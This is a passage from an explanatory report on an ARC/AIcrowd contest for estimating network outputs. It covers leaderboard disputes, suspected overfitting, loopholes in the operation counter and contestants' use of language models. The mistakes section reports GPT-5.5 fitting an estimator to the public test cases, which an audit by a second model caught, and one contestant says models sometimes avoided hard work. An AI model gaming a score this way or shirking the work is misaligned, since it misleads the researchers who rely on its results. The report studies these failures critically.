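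AIcrowd's June contest page also describes this as a prize for the clearest write-up among entries above a certain score. Under ARC's later guidelines, the idea matters most, and the write-up serves mainly to explain it.

### A high score or a new idea

In Phase 1 the two kinds of prize favoured different programs, and Team Puffi submitted one of each. The entry meant to rank highly relies mainly on sampling. The other, which uses compressed fourth cumulants, calculates everything from the weights, but its score was 18 times worse.

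The calculation is much closer to what ARC says it wants, because it greatly improved on ARC's own K = 3 method. But if ARC had read only the top ten write-ups in Phase 1, it would have missed this one and the one by pscamillo, who scored 2.45 × 10⁻⁶ with covariance propagation and the unexplained factor of 0.992.

The conflict remains in Phase 2, but it is smaller because calculation from the weights also gives the better scores. The last three changes to 504aldo's entry were all faster ways of multiplying matrices. They lowered its score by 31 per cent, from 7.80 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.40 × 10⁻⁹, and count in full towards a score prize, but they should count for little with ARC. The rule that recreates fourth cumulants from covariances should count for more with ARC, although it depends on fitted numbers.

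In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry writes that the score prizes reward keeping a method secret, while the contribution prize rewards explaining it. The Phase 1 leaderboard had 311 entrants, and about 20 participants published their findings. One write-up compared its entry with 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 had scored better, almost all of them undocumented.

504aldo published the code for an entry early, in September. Another contestant later counted 13 exact copies of the entry on the leaderboard under other names. Someone also reduced its computation by 7 to 22 per cent without losing accuracy, which gave scores from 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁹, all better than the original. 504aldo had released the code under a licence that allowed this and was pleased that people were using it. A contestant with a realistic chance of winning $50,000 would have had good reason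 to wait before publishing.

### Suspicions of overfitting

Every entry in a round is tested on the same 50 public networks, so contestants could tune their programs to those networks without getting better at the general problem. In the extreme case, a program could store the answers, recognise each public network by its weights and look up the result. The final-layer averages of 50 Phase 1 networks are 12,800 numbers, which take up about a thousandth of the 50 megabytes of files that AIcrowd allowed.

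marius_binner raised the question because of one particular entry, number 321819. It used exactly the same amount of computation on every hidden network, but varying amounts on the public ones. marius_binner thought this very unlikely to happen by chance. AIcrowd's reply did not discuss the entry. It said that the hidden networks were there to detect such differences, and that teams which deliberately optimised for the public leaderboard should expect to do worse in the rerun. No known evidence connects this entry with the two that later disappeared from the top.

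In a milder form of the same problem, jamesrahenry reports that some contestants used hundreds of submissions to learn the peculiarities of the public networks. Another contestant found that these networks were unusually easy, and that chance would produce such an easy set about once in 500 draws. This fits skibidi toilet's worse score on new networks. An easy set improves everyone's score, so by itself it needn't change the ranking, but the public scores are likely to be better than those in the rerun.

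### Two unexplained scores at the top of Phase 1

Until mid-August, the two leading Phase 1 entries had scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The best entry with a published description scored 8.55 × 10⁻⁸, about 900 times the first score and nearly 60 times the second. Because the compute factor can't fall below 0.1, the raw error behind the lowest score was at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Plain sampling would need at least 44 million runs, nearly 700 times the budget, to reach an error that low.

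Other contestants tried to work out how this was possible. amalgonim went through the legitimate constructions and concluded that none could reach that accuracy. qi_zhang5 looked for a loophole in how operations were counted and found none in the standard functions. There was one elsewhere. For one form of tensor product, flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions. This roughly doubled the number of runs an entry could make, which is far too little to explain the two leading scores. Liston had used this loophole in an entry that scored 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, then reported it to AIcrowd, declared the score invalid and did not select the entry for the rerun.

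AIcrowd recalculated the public scores at the end of the round, and by 18 August both entries were gone from the leaderboard. One of their authors was now in 32nd place with a different entry and an ordinary score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. One other entry's score changed by about 3 per cent, and the rest of the leaderboard was practically unchanged, so a general change in the counting rules doesn't seem to explain why the two entries disappeared.

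AIcrowd gave no reason for the removals when it announced Phase 2 that day, and *A technique census of Phase 1* quotes none. The organisers' general rules forbid contestants to modify flopscope, read the secret seeds or look at the grader's internal data. The Alignment Research Center had warned from the start that a program could cheat the operation counter, for instance by changing the counts in memory, and that contestants were responsible for making sure theirs did not.

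jamesrahenry concludes that the organisers had come to agree with the contestants who thought the scores could not be genuine. That is plausible, but it goes further than anything AIcrowd has said. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether the entries broke a rule, benefited from a fault in the grading, or left the leaderboard for some other reason.

The removals also undermine part of trim_qewas's work. trim_qewas had examined the entry that scored 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to find out what kind of method could reach first place. That entry gave exact averages for the first layer, skipped nearly all later layers, had no sampling noise, and used slightly less than a tenth of the budget. trim_qewas inferred that the winning method was not based on moments and perhaps worked with directions instead.

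These observations may be accurate, but they describe an entry that is no longer in the contest, so they are not evidence of what a legitimate method would have to look like. The census gives them too much weight by keeping them as conditions for a leading method and suggesting that the new leader fits them.

### Provisional standings

ednacob moved from third place to first in Phase 1. The entry scored 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, with a raw error of 3.63 × 10⁻⁸, and used about half the budget. Plain sampling would need around 1.2 million runs to reach the same raw error, or 18 times the whole budget. ednacob has not published a description of the method.

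The raw error of ednacob's entry is about a fifth of that of the best entries with 129 bases. By kaileh57's theorem, fixed sets of directions can hardly be improved, so jamesrahenry suspects that ednacob found a way to weight the bases differently for each network. In andrei_bulzan's test, weights chosen using the true averages lowered the error by a factor of about 5.5, close to ednacob's factor of 5.2.

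This is a guess based on two similar numbers. A control variate with a much more accurate calculation of a late layer could produce the same gain, and so could some fitting to the public networks, which only the rerun can rule out.

The table gives the last known public positions of the leading entries and the best documented ones. The Phase 1 scores date from 18 August and the Phase 2 scores from 10 September, five weeks before submissions closed. Phase 2 scores marked "about" are derived from the reported errors and compute use.

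| Round | Contestant | Public position | Adjusted score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | ednacob | 1st | 1.85 × 10⁻⁸ | not published |
| Phase 1 | skibidi toilet | around 10th | 8.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 129 bases, with sorted neurons |
| Phase 1 | Team Puffi | just behind | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 129 bases, with a control variate |
| Phase 2 | marius_binner | 1st | about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | not published |
| Phase 2 | Team Puffi, suliman_tadros, J2W | near the top | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ | not published |
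| Phase 2 | 504aldo | 10th of 139 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ | third cumulants, with approximate fourth ones |

The Phase 2 ranking is especially uncertain. The leading scores were within about 20 per cent of each other, and contestants could still submit new entries. AIcrowd also continues to review entries for banned computation after grading them, so an entry can appear on the leaderboard before it has passed this review. Contestants had reported further errors in how flopscope counts operations. AIcrowd planned to correct some of these and regrade the affected entries before letting teams choose their entries for the rerun.

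Neither AIcrowd nor ARC appears to have published official results for either phase by 4 December 2026, although the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. The Phase 1 rerun was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. ARC's blog listed no post about results on 12 November, and the note that Hilton and colleagues published there on 4 December does not report any. AIcrowd has promised a report with the final leaderboard, comparisons with standard methods and a classification of contestants' methods.

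## How contestants used language models

The Alignment Research Center encouraged contestants to use language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, as much as they found helpful. Contestants didn't have to understand the code that a model wrote.

ARC believes it can now make progress on some of its core problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means making many changes and keeping those that improve a numerical score. Language models are quickly getting better at such work, and ARC wants to be ready to take full advantage of them. Its earlier prizes were for problems that were more educational or less central to its research.

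ARC was unsure whether strong entries written mostly by models would provide insights beyond the contest, but it thought the experiment was worth doing. The contest tests models more loosely than ARC's conjecture about always beating sampling, which an OpenAI model refuted with a formal counterexample. A score can guide research only if a better score means progress on the real problem. In the discussion under andrei_bulzan's *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801* (2026), Cipo of Team Puffi doubted that this was true of the contest's score. Cipo suggested reducing the computation budget or making sampling too computationally demanding, to push contestants towards the core of the problem.

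### What contestants disclosed

In its guidelines for the contribution prize, the Alignment Research Center asked contestants to be fully open about how much of their code and text came from models. It also asked them to make clear when nobody had checked a model's explanation of why something worked. According to jamesrahenry, nearly every write-up from the end of Phase 1 disclosed that models had run most of the experiments under a person's direction.

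According to 504aldo, Claude wrote every line of the Phase 2 estimator, every test script and a log of about 90 findings. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments, read the results and decided what to submit. The work started from the algorithm of Wu and colleagues and ARC's reference code, so Claude didn't have to invent the basic method.

504aldo backed each claim with a measurement and labelled two of Claude's explanations as unvalidated, one of why the fourth cumulants follow the covariances and the other a guess about how the leading entries work. Publishing the code allowed further checks. When another team tested the rule for fourth cumulants, 504aldo found that the write-up had mixed up two versions of the rule. The quoted fit used values after the ReLU and came from only two networks, while the final program used values before the ReLU, where the fit was better. The mistake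 was in the description, so it did not affect the graded error.

andrei_bulzan left even the editing of code to models. *A technique census of Phase 1* quotes the 82-page report as saying "I have not touched one line in Visual Studio Code", a widely used code editor. andrei_bulzan used billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) across several families of models. The report asks whether its author was an "orchestrator" or a "curious sidekick", and jamesrahenry reads the answer as drifting towards the sidekick.

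The figures in that report took more human work. andrei_bulzan threw away GPT-5.6's first attempt at one explanation, then asked for a simpler drawing and corrected it over several rounds. andrei_bulzan advised other contestants to describe each figure in their own words, work on one at a time, and avoid prompts written by a model.

Pepper directed the research on the fully learned calculation and made the decisions. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, Pepper discloses that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 did much of the coding, analysis and drafting. Opus 5 also wrote the paper's text and measured which parts of the program mattered, and Pepper listed it as a co-author.

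Other contestants describe a more even division of work. In *Public #16 → #40 despite a better score*, konstantin_baltsat reports using ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Claude to search the literature, derive formulas, design experiments and draft text. konstantin_baltsat chose which experiments to run, and several of the models' ideas were eliminated by tests with criteria fixed in advance. In *Private-Safe Structural Monte Carlo for Wide Random ReLU MLPs* (2026), nitiz_khanal also reports using models at every stage, but checking the numbers against the source code, the experiment logs and the official grading.

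bgrubbs1984 was blunter in the discussion under *A technique census of Phase 1*, saying that AI had done the bulk of the work and that "I was kind of worthless this phase 1". This contestant normally has two models check each other's facts. For one table summarising other people's papers, bgrubbs1984 skipped that step, and the table needed corrections.

### Mistakes and how people found them

In the most serious known failure, GPT-5.5 fitted an estimator to the public test cases. A contestant had asked it to improve the estimator in repeated rounds, became suspicious when the score suddenly got much better, and had a second model audit the work. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the audit found the fitting. The improved score was therefore weak evidence of how the estimator would do on new networks. The contestant then prohibited fitting to the tests and later stopped the models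 from judging entries on test networks the models had generated.

A quieter error in the same project affected which ideas survived. The contestant's scripts ran an estimator three times and tried to separate its systematic error from its random error. If b² is the squared systematic error and σ² is the variance of one run, the expected squared errors are

one run: M₁ = b² + σ²

average of three runs: M₃ = b² + σ²/3

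The scripts recorded M₃ as b², so an estimator with no systematic error appeared to have b² = σ²/3. The correct formula is b² = (3M₃ − M₁)/2. The mistake reversed at least one decision about whether an idea had passed its test. Unlike the fitting to public networks, it would not have produced a suspiciously good score, and it could have led the contestant to abandon a useful idea.

*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes a project in which Claude produced the code, experiments and write-up, working interactively with the contestant. For most of the project, they wrongly believed that covariance propagation was beating sampling, and that sampling would need about 10,000 runs to match it. They had misread a table in the starter kit, taking a column for the sampler's error when it gave the error of covariance propagation, measured against a sampled reference.

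When they finally ran plain sampling through the official scorer, 5,000 runs had a raw error of 1.17 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 8.37 × 10⁻⁵ for the calculation. They switched to sampling with better-chosen inputs, and their graded score improved 23-fold. It's unclear whether Claude or the contestant misread the table. The finished write-up gives sampling's advantage as a factor of 4.4, but the errors in its own table differ by a factor of seven.

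Pepper spent a long time working on an attention network that contributed almost nothing. This is harder to blame on the models, since a researcher working alone could have made the same mistake. Pepper discovered how little the network contributed only when Opus 5 removed parts of the finished program to measure their effects for the write-up. Shortcuts in testing had also misled Pepper. Swapping a new part into a trained program without retraining the rest gave the wrong impression all six times.

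andrei_bulzan warned that models left to improve a program in a loop tend to stall in a local minimum, where no small change helps but a different approach might. New input sometimes got contestants out. bgrubbs1984 and Claude had been trying for a week when Codex, running in a mode that keeps working towards a set goal, gained 10 to 15 places on the leaderboard. Another contestant credited the code and notes that 504aldo published with getting them out of a local minimum.

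### More output than people could follow

Language models let contestants produce experiments and text faster than people could absorb them. Team Puffi used AI for research, brainstorming, coding and writing. Cipo described repeatedly ending up with "research debt" and struggling to recover the big picture. Cipo also found the newest models cryptic and said they sometimes avoided hard work.

Reviewers had a similar problem. Sharada Mohanty of AIcrowd wrote that many of the Phase 1 write-ups were mainly the work of language models. Mohanty didn't object to that, but thought a few more hours of human attention would have made the vast majority clearer. Cipo, who had struggled with reports of 20 to 50 pages, proposed a ten-page limit. andrei_bulzan preferred to let contestants choose the format, but agreed that this made write-ups harder to compare.

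OpenAI saw a similar mix of benefits and problems in its own machine-learning contest. *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that coding agents made experiments easier to run and helped more people take part. They also made it harder to review entries, score them and decide who deserved credit.

With a model's help, one contestant improved the score of 504aldo's estimator by adding levels of Strassen–Winograd multiplication. The contestant thought the extra levels also left more of the time limit unused, because they removed operations. This explanation is doubtful even though the score improved, since each level saves arithmetic by splitting the work into more steps. The contestant had marked it as a belief and not a measurement, as ARC asks in its guidelines.

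### Why several teams built the same construction

The census counts four separate builds of the complete set of 129 mutually unbiased bases. andrei_bulzan and skibidi toilet also used the set. jamesrahenry argues that people who arrive at the same structure without talking to each other usually do so because the structure was there to be found. andrei_bulzan suspects that contestants may have reached similar constructions because they used similar language models.

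The dates support jamesrahenry's view that at least the first two builds were independent. konstantin_baltsat's entry reached 16th place on 28 July, and skye_nygaard submitted theirs on 29 July but did not prepare the write-up until 3 August. Neither could have copied the other's write-up. The later teams might have learned from earlier work in the week between 3 August and the end of the round.

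Independent teams can still share a source. The construction was already in the mathematical literature, and models trained on much the same texts may well produce it when asked for evenly spread directions in 256 dimensions. In their forum disclosures, konstantin_baltsat and Team Puffi do not say whether a person or a model first proposed using it.

The theorems of ely2sh and kaileh57 are much better evidence about whether the construction is good than the number of teams that agreed on it. The theorems hold no matter who or what suggested the set. Agreement alone can mislead, as it did when several contestants made the same sign error in their corrections for skewness.

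The documented teams converged on a very good fixed set of directions, but none of them got the best score. In Phase 1, ednacob had a much lower error, and if that result holds up on new networks, the documented teams missed a better method. Using similar language models could have contributed to this by steering many contestants towards the same part of the literature.

We could test this by giving several models the problem without access to the forum, counting how often each proposes the Kerdock code, and comparing the results with those of people working without models. Nobody appears to have run this test.

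### How much the disclosures can establish

The graded scores don't depend on what contestants say about themselves, so 504aldo's entry shows that code written entirely by a model can greatly improve on the organisers' example and beat sampling by a wide margin. The published code and logs make the results easier to check than the division of labour, and we can't verify who had which idea. Contestants had a reason to disclose their use of models, because ARC asked them to, but they may also have wanted to emphasise their own direction of the work.

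Some of the evidence is also second-hand. jamesrahenry prepared the census with a language model's help, and small details can change in retelling. For instance, jamesrahenry later wrote in an overview that andrei_bulzan never opened a code editor, but the quoted sentence is only about not touching a line in one particular editor.

The sample is small and selective. Most entrants, including the leaders of both rounds, have not described their methods publicly, so outsiders can't tell how much of the best work came from models. Nearly everyone who described their work at the end of Phase 1 had used models, and no one repeated a project without them, so we don't know whether 504aldo would have reached the same result more slowly without Claude, or not at all.

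The most useful examples for ARC's question about general insights came from explaining entries rather than improving their scores. kaileh57's theorem, ely2sh's account of the missing basis and Pepper's discovery about the attention network all came after the entries were submitted and changed no graded score. Optimizing only for the score would therefore have given little reason to look for them.

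andrei_bulzan proposed using the contest problem as a standing test of language models, scored by the lowest adjusted score a model can reach in four hours. Such a test would allow a fairer comparison between models than the contest did. To measure how much models add to human research, it would also need teams of people who work on the same problem without them.
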